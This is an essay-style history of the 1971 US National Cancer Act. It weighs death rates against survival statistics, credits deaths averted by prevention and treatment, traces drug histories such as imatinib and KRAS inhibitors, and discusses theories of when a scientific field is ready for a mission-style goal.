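The campaigners of 1971 had promised fewer cancer deaths, but finding the first oncogenes did not reduce them. *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), published in the NCI's journal for the Act's twentieth anniversary, collected statements from people who had created or run the cancer programme. Richard Nixon wrote that the cancer death rate had "moderately increased" while survival had "increased dramatically", with the share of patients alive five years after treatment rising from 40% in 1970 to more than 50%. Official statistics supported both statements. Critics judged the programme by the death rate, while its managers often preferred the survival rate.

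### The age-adjusted death rate

Cancer mostly kills older people, so an ageing country can have more cancer deaths even while the risk at every age is falling. To remove this effect, statisticians calculate the death rate in each age group and then average those rates using a fixed mix of ages. Here is an imaginary country of a million people:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 900,000 | 800,000 |
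| People 65 and over | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 people under 65 | 50 | 40 |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 people 65 and over | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total cancer deaths | 1,450 | 1,920 |
| Deaths per 100,000, unadjusted | 145 | 192 |
| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted to Year 1's ages | 145 | 116 |

The risk falls by 20% in both age groups, yet deaths rise by about a third because there are twice as many old people. The adjusted rate for Year 2 applies that year's risks to Year 1's population: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 800 = 116. Something similar happened in the United States in 2023. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly review (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), reports that 4,981 more people died of cancer that year than in 2022, while the age-adjusted rate fell by 1.5%.

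Samuel Broder, the NCI's director in 1991, wrote that mortality had fallen among people under 65, with less progress against the common solid tumours in older patients. A single overall death rate can hide such differences, and its trend depends partly on how much weight the fixed age mix gives each group.

### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

A five-year survival rate is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, usually adjusted for their risk of dying of something else. Because the five years start at diagnosis, doctors can raise the rate by finding tumours sooner, even if no one lives longer. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 regardless of treatment. He counts as a five-year survivor if a test finds the tumour at 63, but not if he is diagnosed at 67 after seeing a doctor about symptoms.

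Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them survive for five years. If doctors also diagnose 100 people with harmless tumours, 140 out of 200 survive, and the five-year survival rate rises from 40% to 70% even though the same 60 people die.

Prostate cancer shows how much earlier diagnosis can inflate survival rates. Siegel and colleagues report five-year survival of 68% for men diagnosed in the mid-1970s and 97% for those diagnosed in the mid-1990s. By then, a blood test was detecting huge numbers of tumours without symptoms. The prostate cancer death rate did not peak until 1993. It then fell by half, partly because earlier diagnosis does save some lives, but a rise in survival can't show how many. Death rates are the better guide because they don't depend on when doctors diagnose the cancer.

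### Bailar's two verdicts

John Bailar, a statistician who had worked at the NCI for many years, and Elaine Smith argued in *Progress against Cancer?* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1986) that the country was losing the war on cancer. They considered the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers together the best single measure of progress, and it had risen by almost 9% between 1962 and 1982. They called some 35 years of effort focused largely on treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted research to shift towards prevention.

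Vincent DeVita, who then ran the NCI, aimed to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. He and others replied that figures ending in 1982 came too early to reflect the newest treatments. DeVita was still making a version of this argument in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act*, writing that new treatments had been slow to affect national figures because they had to pass through a complicated medical system. Defenders also pointed out that lung cancer accounted for much of the rise.

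The point about lung cancer was correct, but it supported Bailar's case as much as the NCI's. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so many of the deaths in 1982 came from cigarettes smoked before the Act. No research programme begun in 1971 could have prevented most of them, so the rising death rate was weak evidence that the research was bad. It was much better evidence for Bailar's recommendation, because the largest cause of cancer death was one people already knew how to avoid.

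Bailar returned to the subject with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), which reported that the death rate was 6.0% higher in 1994 than in 1970, though it had fallen by 1.0% since 1991. They credited the recent improvement mainly to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner of the NCI replied in the same journal with an article whose title contrasted "defeatism" with "the reality of progress". The fall since 1991 could have been a pause in the rise, and neither side could have known that the death rate would keep falling for decades.

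### The fall since 1991

By 2023 the age-adjusted death rate was 34% below its 1991 peak, according to Siegel and colleagues. They estimate that 4.8 million fewer people died than if the rates had stayed at their peak. To get this figure, they applied the peak-year death rate for each age and sex to the population in every later year, then subtracted the actual deaths. About two-thirds of the averted deaths were among men, whose death rate had peaked higher and fell faster. The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026) notes that the American Association for Cancer Research put the fall at 35% in its September report. One more year of decline at the recent pace would account for the difference.

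The NCI publishes its own figures jointly with the American Cancer Society and two other bodies. Attobrah (2026), in *Annual Report to the Nation*, summarises for patients their latest report, released on 22 September 2026. Cancer death rates fell for both sexes from 2019 to 2023, mainly because of lung cancer. Between 2004 and 2023, the lung cancer death rate fell by 52% in men and 37% in women. Over almost the same period, the rate of new lung cancer diagnoses fell less, by 38% in men and 15% in women.

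Lung cancer deaths per diagnosis fell by about a quarter in both sexes. Fewer people were getting the disease, and those who got it were also less likely to die of it. Part of the fall in deaths per diagnosis came from treatment, and some came from catching tumours while surgeons could still remove them. Some may only reflect the detection of harmless tumours.

Death rates from some other cancers have risen. The rate for womb cancer has been rising for 26 years, and deaths from bowel cancer are rising by about 1% a year among adults under 55. Pancreatic cancer mortality rose slowly from the mid-1990s and has only recently levelled off.

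### How many deaths each kind of effort averted

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) estimated how many deaths from five cancers each kind of effort had averted. They used computer models that simulate Americans born in different years, with their smoking habits, tumours, tests and treatments. For most of the cancers, they first simulated deaths as if care had stayed as it was in 1975, or in 1990 for prostate cancer. They then added the advances and counted how many fewer deaths occurred in the simulation.

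The breast cancer figures from Goddard's team show how the subtraction works. In the models, there were 2.71 million deaths by 2020 with no advances. Adding better treatment cut that by 770,000, and then adding screening cut it by another 260,000. The order matters because better drugs save some women whom screening would otherwise have saved. The team gave treatment the credit for those women, but screening would have received more credit if it had been added first.

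| Cancer | Deaths with no advances | Averted by prevention or screening | Averted by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9,200,000 | 3,390,000 | 60,000 |
| Bowel | 3,450,000 | 740,000 | 200,000 |
| Breast | 2,710,000 | 260,000 | 770,000 |
| Prostate | 1,010,000 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| Cervix | 370,000 | 160,000 | negligible |
| **All five** | | **4,750,000** | **1,200,000** |

Together these advances averted 5.94 million deaths, and prevention and screening accounted for 80% of them. Less smoking averted 3.39 million lung cancer deaths, or 57% of the total. *Maintaining momentum*, a review of lung cancer in the United States, similarly finds that lung cancer accounted for nearly half of the cancer deaths averted between 1991 and 2021.

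The total is larger than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million, even though it covers only five cancers, because the two estimates rest on different assumptions. Siegel's team assumed that death rates had stayed at their peak. Goddard and colleagues assumed that Americans had kept smoking as they did before the Surgeon General's 1964 warning, which would have pushed the lung cancer rate well above its actual peak.

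Their selection of cancers understates the contribution of treatment. The five caused 42% of cancer deaths, but the study leaves out the leukaemias, lymphomas, testicular cancer and melanoma, which include some of the cancers that drugs treat most effectively. It counts lung cancer treatments only from 2014. Because it counts deaths rather than years of life, curing a child of leukaemia would have counted for no more than delaying a death at 80. The new drugs have also had little time to affect a total that starts in 1975. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival at each stage of disease averted nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019.

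Even with a generous allowance for all this, the decline in smoking would still be the largest single cause of the fall in cancer deaths. The Act deserves some credit for that decline, since the NCI later paid for anti-smoking campaigns in 17 states, but smoking had begun to decline before 1971, and taxes, advertising bans and changing social norms contributed a lot.

The microbiologist John Cairns complained early on that the war on cancer put too much hope in treatment and too little effort into studying where and why cancer occurs. Brickley reports in *The 21st Century War on Cancer* that Cairns later thought treatment and early detection might have helped lower the death rate from breast cancer. The models' results support him on both counts. Cairns also mentioned stomach cancer, which was one of the deadliest cancers in the United States in the 1930s and then became far less common without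 any planned effort. Refrigerators probably helped by replacing salt and smoke as ways to preserve food.

### From the Philadelphia chromosome to imatinib, 1960–2001

Deaths averted since 1975 are a poor test of whether understanding cancer leads to better drugs, because the understanding was so recent. Individual drugs are more informative. Chronic myeloid leukaemia is the case people usually cite:

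- **1960.** Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' leukaemia cells.
- **1973.** Janet Rowley in Chicago showed that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces.
- **1982–1985.** Several groups found that the swap joins a gene called *ABL* to part of another, *BCR*. Virologists already knew *ABL* from a mouse leukaemia virus, and knew that its protein was a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on by attaching phosphate to them. The joined gene makes a version that doesn't switch off.
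- **1990.** Researchers put the joined gene into the bone marrow of mice, which developed a similar leukaemia. The gene was therefore a cause of the disease.
- **1996.** Brian Druker in Oregon and Nicholas Lydon's group at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy reported that a small molecule, later named imatinib, blocked the enzyme and killed cells that depended on it.
- **2001.** In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on an adequate dose. US regulators approved the drug in May.

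Thirty of the 41 years were spent finding the cause of the disease, and only eleven passed between the mouse experiment and the approval. Once the cause was known, chemists had a specific target and could quickly test whether a molecule hit it. Five-year survival rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, according to Siegel and colleagues, who credit imatinib and similar drugs. Most of that gain is probably real rather than an effect of earlier diagnosis, because nobody screens healthy people for this leukaemia, although routine blood tests do catch some cases early.

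Chronic myeloid leukaemia was also an unusually easy target. Nearly every patient has the same genetic fault, and in the early stage of the disease the leukaemia cells depend on it. Most solid tumours, by contrast, have several important mutations. Chronic myeloid leukaemia makes up about 0.5% of new cancer cases in the United States, so even a perfect drug would hardly lower the national death rate.

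### From *ras* to a KRAS drug, 1982–2026

Biologists learned in 1982 that mutated *ras* genes can cause cancer. People have three *ras* genes, and one of them, *KRAS*, is mutated in many lung and bowel cancers and in more than 90% of pancreatic cancers. A drug that blocked the KRAS protein would have been valuable, but the first one reached patients 39 years after the 1982 discovery.

The KRAS protein stays on while it holds a molecule called GTP, and the mutation stops it from breaking the GTP down. Imatinib works by taking the place of a similar molecule in the ABL enzyme, but that approach failed with KRAS because the protein binds GTP extremely tightly and cells contain a lot of it. The rest of the protein's surface looked too smooth for a drug to bind to.

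In the 1990s companies tried to target KRAS indirectly. KRAS works only when it is attached to the inside of the cell's outer membrane, and an enzyme adds the fatty tail that anchors it there. Drugs that blocked this enzyme worked in mice with a related *ras* gene, but in human tumours a second enzyme could add a tail to KRAS instead, and the trials were mostly disappointing.

In 2013, Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco published a way to inhibit one mutant form of KRAS. The G12C mutation puts the amino acid cysteine at the twelfth position in the protein. Cysteine is chemically reactive, so Shokat's group searched for small molecules that would bond to it permanently, and found some that fit into a pocket nobody had noticed. The pocket is open when the protein is off, and a molecule bound there keeps it off. The molecules don't affect normal KRAS because it has no cysteine at that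 position.

The US regulator approved sotorasib, a drug built on this idea, in May 2021 for lung cancers with the G12C mutation. Tumours shrank substantially in 36% of patients. In a later trial, the drug held the cancer back for a median of 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 for standard chemotherapy, but patients did not live measurably longer. This was a modest result after four decades of work on one of the best understood faults in cancer.

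Sotorasib was of little use against pancreatic cancer, where G12C is rare. Pancreatic cancer kills more than 50,000 Americans a year, and its most common form has a five-year survival rate of 8%. Daraxonrasib, from Revolution Medicines, works on many *ras* mutations. It binds to cyclophilin A, a common protein inside cells, and the pair then clamps onto RAS while it is switched on. In 2026 the company reported a phase III trial, the large final trial before approval, in patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had already had one treatment. The drug roughly doubled median survival compared with chemotherapy, to a little over a year, which is a large improvement but still far from a cure.

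The *ras* drugs took so long because chemists didn't know how to make them, although biologists understood the fault well enough to say what a drug should do. An engineering project begun in 1982 would have missed a deadline of ten or even thirty years, though an observer at the time could reasonably have thought that the discovery made cancer ready for such a project.

### Platinum and testicular cancer

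Doctors had meanwhile learned to cure most cases of one solid tumour without knowing what caused the disease. In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, was testing whether electric fields affected the growth of bacteria. The bacteria stopped dividing and grew into long threads. Rosenberg's group traced the effect to platinum compounds from the electrodes, and reported in 1969 that one of them, cisplatin, shrank tumours in mice.

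The NCI helped bring the compound into trials on patients. It damaged the kidneys and caused severe vomiting, but testicular tumours responded very well. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn at Indiana University began combining it with two older drugs in men whose testicular cancer had spread. The cancer disappeared completely in 33 of the first 47 patients he could assess. Jonathan Rhoads, who had chaired the NCI's advisory board, wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that only a few such cases had been curable before and that many, perhaps most, now were.

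Researchers knew that cisplatin damages DNA, but many other drugs do too. They did not know which fault made a testicular cell cancerous, or why testicular tumours were so much more sensitive to it than lung or bowel tumours. Both sides of the 1971 argument could claim the cure, because it came from an experiment on bacteria that no cancer plan would have included, and then from an organised system for testing drugs on patients. Doctors gave cisplatin to people with many other cancers, but it usually prolonged their lives without curing them, and no one had a theory that could predict which other tumours would respond as well.

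### Most cancer drugs fail in trials

Drug developers still can't predict very well what will work. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) followed drugs through trials between 2000 and 2015, counting each drug separately for each disease it was meant to treat. Of the cancer programmes that entered a first trial in people, 3.4% ended in approval, compared with 13.8% across medicine and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. An industry study covering 2011 to 2020 found a narrower gap, with approval rates of 5.3% for cancer and 7.9% overall.

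Ignorance of biology only partly explains the low success rate. Companies often try one cancer drug against many kinds of tumour, and each failed attempt lowers the rate. Regulators and patients also accept a lower chance of success when the alternative is death. Still, Wong and colleagues found that cancer programmes that chose patients by a biological marker, such as a particular mutation, succeeded 10.7% of the time, against 1.6% for the rest. Most programmes with a marker still failed, and the marker may not explain the whole difference, since companies tend to have one when they already understand the disease better.

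### The two Moonshots

In 2016 the US government again invoked the moon landing when it launched the Cancer Moonshot, led by Vice President Joe Biden. The goal was to make a decade's worth of progress in five years, and Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years. The money paid for more than 200 research projects, but nobody had defined a decade's worth of progress, so it is impossible to tell whether the programme met its goal.

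As president, Biden relaunched the programme in 2022 with a measurable goal of halving the age-adjusted death rate within 25 years. That requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, but the average since 1991 has been about 1.3%, and the latest annual figure is 1.5%. At 1.5% a year, the rate would be down by 31% in 2047. Goddard and colleagues also conclude that the country will miss the goal unless progress speeds up. It is too early to call the goal a failure, since national figures so far cover only the first year, but the result of DeVita's similar target for 2000 is not encouraging, because the death rate fell by less than a tenth between 1985 and 2000.

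### What the Act itself changed

These figures can't show what would have happened if Congress had spent the same money without the National Cancer Act. That was close to the real alternative in 1971, when the medical schools supported a large increase in funding and objected mainly to who would control it. The US cancer death rate depended above all on smoking, and other countries don't provide a clean comparison because their doctors read the same journals and prescribe the same drugs. The long delays between discoveries and drugs make the Act's effect even harder to isolate. Imatinib began with a discovery made eleven years before the Act, and the *ras* drugs are arriving more than fifty years after it.

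People who ran the programme have been more confident. DeVita claimed that without the Act, new treatments would have reached patients decades later. He also said that in the 1980s the NCI had about a quarter of the NIH's budget and supported half of the country's molecular biology research. If that is right, the cancer programme became a main source of money for basic science, which its critics had expected to lose funding. But other institutes might have paid for much of the same work if they had received the money. And as Rhoads conceded, much of the progress in leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease came before the Act.

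The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* summarizes how the publication's editor, Paul Goldberg, and Otis Brawley, a cancer doctor at Johns Hopkins University, assessed the Act at its fiftieth anniversary. They credit it with increasing money and political support for research that scientists proposed themselves, which quickly won over medical school deans who had opposed the Act. They also trace part of the technology behind the Covid-19 vaccines to cancer research.

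Brawley and Goldberg's main criticism is about access to care. They cite an estimate that 132,000 of the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer each year would not die if everyone had the advantages of college graduates, including prevention, screening and treatment. For comparison, the treatment advances that Goddard's team modelled averted an average of about 27,000 deaths a year.

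## Tests of whether a field is ready for a goal, 1963–2012

In 1971 Sidney Farber thought cancer research was ready for a national campaign and John Cooper thought it wasn't, but neither had a test that the other would have accepted. Several people have tried to write such a test. The best-known early attempt dates from 1963 and appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, an anthology the agency compiled in 1970–71 for its research managers.

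### Weinberg and the ripe field

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a wartime reactor had exposed the plutonium problem of 1944. (He is not the Robert Weinberg who isolated a human *ras* gene.) In "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), he asked how a government should divide money between expensive sciences that have little in common. He thought a field's own experts could judge whether it was "ready for exploitation" and whether its scientists were competent. Outsiders should judge whether the results would help technology, neighbouring sciences or society at large. A field deserved large sums only if it passed both tests, because a science can be ready to advance without mattering to anyone outside it.

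He then graded five fields. He gave molecular biology top marks for ripeness and expected it to provide the insights needed to solve cancer. He considered particle physics ripe too, but remote from human affairs, and called nuclear energy "very ripe". The behavioural sciences, in his view, had good people who mostly did not see how to attack their most important problems. He called the ripeness of human spaceflight "somewhat unclear" because nobody knew how well people could tolerate space.

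The 1963 essay never quite defines ripeness. In a 1965 sequel on medical research, Weinberg called a field ripe if a lack of large-scale support was the main thing holding it back. By that measure he put particle physics and astronomy ahead of medicine at first sight, though he suspected that medical scientists were underselling themselves. He still wanted medicine to come first because disease, like war, is urgent, and a country at war accepts a poor return on its money.

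Suppose a hundred laboratories make ten useful findings a year, and a second hundred would add only one more, at ten times the cost per finding. Weinberg would still have paid for the second hundred, unless they hindered the others so much that the total fell below ten.

Almost any budget for cancer research could pass that test in 1971. Passing it did not justify a deadline, though, and Weinberg knew how badly experts could misjudge one. In 1952 the United States had begun a large effort to control nuclear fusion because people thought success was much closer than it was. His evidence that biology was ripe included the discovery of viruses in animal leukaemias, and a centrifuge at Oak Ridge that had helped a colleague find "virus-like particles" in leukaemic blood. Both were reasonable grounds for optimism in 1965, but the planned search for a human leukaemia virus failed.

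Weinberg also pointed out that research has to compete with using what people already know. A government with $200 million a year to slow population growth in India could study fertility or hand out existing contraceptives. He wrote that scientists asked how to solve a complex social problem usually recommend more science. The cancer campaigners faced a similar choice between funding research and acting on what was already known about cigarettes.

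### The Starnberg group and mature theory

In the early 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who worked at a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, near Munich, asked when an outside purpose can guide the development of a theory as well as its use. They called this "finalization", from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose. In their account, many basic sciences go through three phases:

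1. Researchers explore. They collect and classify results, and rival theories compete, but no theory is strong enough to show which problem should come next. Mechanics before Newton was like this, and so was genetics before the double helix.
2. A strong theory organises the field. Its gaps and puzzles largely determine what researchers do next, which leaves little room for anybody else's priorities.
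3. The theory matures. It has answered the field's fundamental questions, and nothing within the science determines which of the many remaining problems to take up. Society can then choose, and researchers will build new theory around the choice.

In fluid mechanics, for example, physicists had general equations for the flow of liquids and gases by the middle of the nineteenth century, but they could not solve them for most practical shapes. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl showed that when air flows fast past a smooth body, friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface. He could use simpler equations inside the layer and ignore friction outside it. Much of the new theory that followed addressed aircraft designers' need to know about lift and drag, but it left the general equations unchanged. The engineers who built the F-1 rocket engine also had the general laws,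 but nobody had found a comparable simplification for unsteady combustion.

*Finalization in science* (1983), an English collection of the group's work, compares fluid mechanics with research on fermentation and includes separate studies of agricultural chemistry and cancer. The group put cancer research in the exploratory phase, along with neurobiology and work on chronic diseases. The group thought practical goals could still have some use at that stage, because a scientist's interests may happen to coincide with a public problem, and the connection can bring money and institutions. But such a match is largely luck, because there is no theory to put the problems in order.

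That describes the Virus Cancer Program fairly well. The goal of a vaccine brought in money, laboratories and supplies, but the best results came from researchers who followed their findings in other directions. The middle phase also fits the politics of the time. Genetics had gained its organising theory in 1953, so molecular biologists had many questions of their own to pursue, and Watson and Luria were among the loudest opponents of the cancer plan.

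Philosophers objected that the group never gave a convincing account of what makes a theory finished. Newton's mechanics looked finished in 1890, and physicists could not have foreseen relativity and quantum theory. The group could have replied that Newton's theory was still complete enough for bridges and Moon rockets. But if "mature" only means good enough for the purpose, the thesis comes close to the claim that a goal can steer a science when the science is able to reach it. Opponents in West Germany also objected on political grounds, because they took the thesis as an invitation for the state to direct research.

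The atomic bomb is a harder case for these tests, because fission theory was still young when the project began. As late as 1963, Weinberg wrote that particle physicists had been only modestly successful at understanding the force that holds the nucleus together. The bomb's designers managed without that understanding because they could measure how nuclei behaved and use the measurements in their calculations. A project can apparently go ahead with a shallow theory if the theory covers the quantities the designers need.

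### Halfway technology

Lewis Thomas, the physician whose committee warned about central planning in the cancer programme, judged a field by the treatments it had produced. His essay "The Technology of Medicine", published in December 1971, described much of modern medicine as "halfway technology", which compensated for the damage a disease did, or postponed death, without affecting the cause of the disease. An iron lung, for example, kept a paralysed polio patient breathing. The polio vaccine, which depended on knowledge of the virus, made the iron lung almost unnecessary and cost far less.

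Thomas put most cancer treatment in the halfway category because surgery, radiation and drugs attacked existing cancer cells but did nothing about the process that makes cells cancerous. He concluded that elaborate, expensive care is a sign of missing knowledge, and that basic research is how to replace such care.

The history of cancer treatment since then only partly supports his view. Doctors cure most children with acute lymphocytic leukaemia, and most men with testicular cancer, using drugs that Thomas would have called halfway. Imatinib acts directly on the fault that causes chronic myeloid leukaemia, yet patients usually take it for years. Thomas was describing the best medicine once it exists. His description is less useful for deciding whether to start a programme, because a halfway treatment may never improve or may become a cure after a few more trials.

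### The Moon and the ghetto

Weinberg had greater hopes for engineering. Johnston (2018) credits him with coining "technological fix" in 1965 to describe an invention that gets around a social problem without having to change people or politics. Weinberg thought such fixes could give big science a new "Apollo project".

After 1969, many Americans asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not repair its own cities. Richard Nelson's *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) began with this question. Part of the answer was political, because people disagreed about what they wanted and who should pay for it. But Nelson thought that even a determined and generous government would have lacked the know-how. Engineers could work out how to build a Moon rocket, but nobody knew a nearly as reliable way to teach poor children to read.

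*The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of lecture slides on the same theme, distinguishes know-how from scientific depth. It describes vaccines as an effective practice with "a shallow scientific base" and education as a technology with "a weak core". A good teacher's results depend on skill and dedication and vary from one class to the next, and a rigid routine often makes them worse. Practices improve where people can experiment with a technology and learn from the results, so researchers can make progress without much theory if their experiments are informative. But when they try a new reading method, it may be hard to tell whether the method helped or the teacher was unusually good.

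### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, published "Three Rules for Technological Fixes" in *Nature*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives the rules and the argument behind them:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution.
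2. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research and development is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination satisfies all three. Almost everything that matters for preventing the disease is in the vaccine, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Some people have always opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds, but it is hard to deny that the diseases became rarer. Agreement on that lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers coordinate without anyone being in command. The first vaccine came from trial and error and folk wisdom more than two hundred years ago, and researchers have had a working product to improve ever since.

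Teaching children to read fails each test. Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that there is plenty of research on it, so a lack of research does not explain the failure. A reading scheme contains only a small part of what makes a child learn, and the rest depends on the teacher, the school and the child. No method has won general acceptance for long. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century.

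They also wrote that when a problem fails the rules, governments can still pay for research but should describe it as a search for fundamental knowledge and new approaches, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. Schmidt's 1973 report to Nixon came much closer to that description than the campaigners' advertisement had, but by then the Act had passed.

The third rule is useful for improving an existing vaccine but not for developing the first one. The atomic bomb had no working core in 1940, and the government built one in five years. Sarewitz and Nelson said only that research was "most likely" to succeed where a core exists, so the bomb doesn't refute them, but it does show that the rule can't be a requirement. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, treat the rules as a broad rule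 of thumb that rests on an unstated theory, and suggest using them to screen technologies as one step in a longer selection process.

### Why the bomb and Apollo are poor templates

A field can pass all these tests and still be unsuited to a project like Apollo. The European Commission (2024) lists the usual features of the classic mission: strong central command, a focus on applied research and deployment, and one public agency that coordinates the work, buys the product and is the main operator. NASA could choose a lunar lander and then use it, but the director of the NCI could not make doctors prescribe a drug or smokers quit.

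Foray and colleagues argued against the two templates in response to calls for a new Manhattan Project on climate change. They point out that most present-day problems involve many users and existing technologies backed by powerful interests, and that anything new has to compete with those technologies. They recommend steady support over decades instead of a push for one breakthrough. They want a central body to set broad priorities and check progress, while research stays fairly decentralised and rival approaches compete. They also want governments to pay for trials in ordinary use, because much of the improvement in a complicated technology comes after people start using it.

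The cancer programme became something close to this. Its more successful parts included clinical trials, competing grants and shared supplies. Foray and colleagues also warn that established firms or user groups may take over a public programme and steer it towards small, near-term improvements. The Zinder committee had found a different kind of takeover in the virus programme.

### Four questions

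Four questions cover most of what these writers looked for. Is there a predictive theory that can rule out bad designs before anybody builds them? Is there a working core, however crude, that researchers can improve? Do the people involved agree on how to measure success? Does a team learn within days or months whether an attempt has worked? The last question comes more from Nelson's interest in learning by experiment than from the three rules, but in the histories it matters at least as much as the others.

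The answers depend on the date, so the table uses the moment when each government made its main commitment.

| | Bomb, December 1942 | Apollo, May 1961 | Cancer, December 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive theory? | Yes for the chain reaction, though key numbers were uncertain | Yes for flight, no for engine combustion or weightlessness | No |
| Working core? | Barely: one reactor producing half a watt | Yes: large rockets and brief human flights | For some cancers: surgery, radiation and a few drug combinations |
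| Agreed measure of success? | Yes: a bomb that explodes | Yes: a landing and a safe return | Not for long: death rates or survival rates |
| Fast feedback? | Mixed: quick in the laboratory, slow for factories and plutonium | Mostly: a bad injector usually failed in seconds | Seldom: years for trials, decades for prevention |

Apollo does well on every test, which is one reason it is such a misleading standard. The atomic bomb project succeeded with almost no core because theory had narrowed the choices to a few and the government could pay to pursue several at once.

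Cancer was too broad a goal to have one answer to each question, so the cancer column leaves out a lot of variation. In childhood leukaemia, doctors already had useful drugs and could soon tell whether a new combination was keeping patients alive longer. Leukaemia therefore did well on three of the four questions and badly only on theory, and its treatment had advanced furthest. Lung cancer had no good drug, and prevention would be slow to show results. A planner in 1971 would have learned more by asking the questions about each disease separately than about cancer as a whole.

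Theory and fast tests also seem to partly substitute for each other. The F-1 engineers lacked a theory but succeeded through repeated testing, while the plutonium designers could use theory to reject a bad bomb design without building it. Most cancer researchers in 1971 had neither a theory that good nor tests that fast, and the lack of both explains their difficulty better than the lack of theory alone.

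### Fitting the questions to the outcomes

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out. Nelson started on the problem with the Moon landing in mind, so Apollo is hardly an independent test of the ideas he drew from it. Sarewitz and Nelson chose vaccination and reading after two centuries of evidence about each.

Three missions are also far too few to establish a rule. Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A rule must forecast success or failure for each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Three missions settle at most three of the sixteen forecasts, which leaves at least 2¹³ = 8,192 rules that fit the record. Most of these are absurd, but "a mission needs a predictive theory" and "a mission needs an agreed measure of success" are both sensible and both fit, and they would lead to opposite advice about a field that had one without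 the other.

Some of the answers for cancer look clear only in hindsight. Farber could have filled in the third column with four hopeful answers and defended each of them. In 1971 the campaigners thought the number of Americans dying of cancer was an excellent measure of success, and the serious dispute over death rates and survival rates came later. Farber would have said that combination chemotherapy was a working core that needed only more money. The virus programme's planners had a theory that predicted tumours in mice.

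A government also cannot safely leave the answers to the experts. Weinberg noticed that scientists reporting on their own fields all reached much the same conclusion, that the field's achievements had been outstanding, "its promise superb and its needs and tastes very expensive".

The fairest test uses judgements that people wrote down before they knew the result, and Weinberg's grades of 1963 are among the few available. He was right that molecular biology would explain a good deal about cancer, although the first drug against a mutant KRAS protein was 58 years away. He doubted human spaceflight and worried that astronauts might not survive re-entry after a long stay in space, but Apollo 11 landed six years later. He was most confident about nuclear energy, his own field, and admitted his bias. He thought the country could develop breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, within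 ten or fifteen years with a tenth of the effort it was putting into human spaceflight. In 1983, Congress stopped funding the main demonstration breeder, planned for Oak Ridge, which had become very expensive while ordinary uranium was still cheap.

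## Other medical missions with missing science, 1955–2026

Cancer, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing are too few cases to choose between rival rules about readiness. Other medical missions add cases with very different results. Efforts to develop an HIV vaccine, gene therapy and a treatment for Alzheimer's disease all ran into gaps in the science. Campaigns against smallpox, polio and COVID-19 succeeded, two of them with surprisingly little theory.

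### The promise of an AIDS vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She said federal research had hit the target "two or three rings away from the bulls-eye". In the statement, which the health official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she promised a blood test within about six months and hoped for a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", though she did not say that it would work. The blood test took a little over ten months. The first American trial of an HIV vaccine in people began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped.

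Her optimism had a reasonable basis. The President's Cancer Panel had argued in 1975 that a polio vaccine became inevitable once scientists had identified the viruses and could grow them. By April 1984, scientists had identified HIV and could grow it in bulk. Some people were still sceptical, including the science journalist Judith Randal in a column for MIT Technology Review.

President Bill Clinton set a firmer goal in his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (1997). He recalled Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon and asked the country to develop an AIDS vaccine within ten years. He admitted that there were no guarantees, but said it was "simply a question of when". *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997) reported that the head of the American vaccine effort thought the timetable was optimistic. Clinton's deadline passed in 2007. By then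 Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, had suggested that a vaccine could arrive as early as 2012 if the world spent £10 billion a year on a new programme, according to a news report quoted in *Vaccine Innovation and Adoption* (Lindner and Blume, 2006).

### Nine trials

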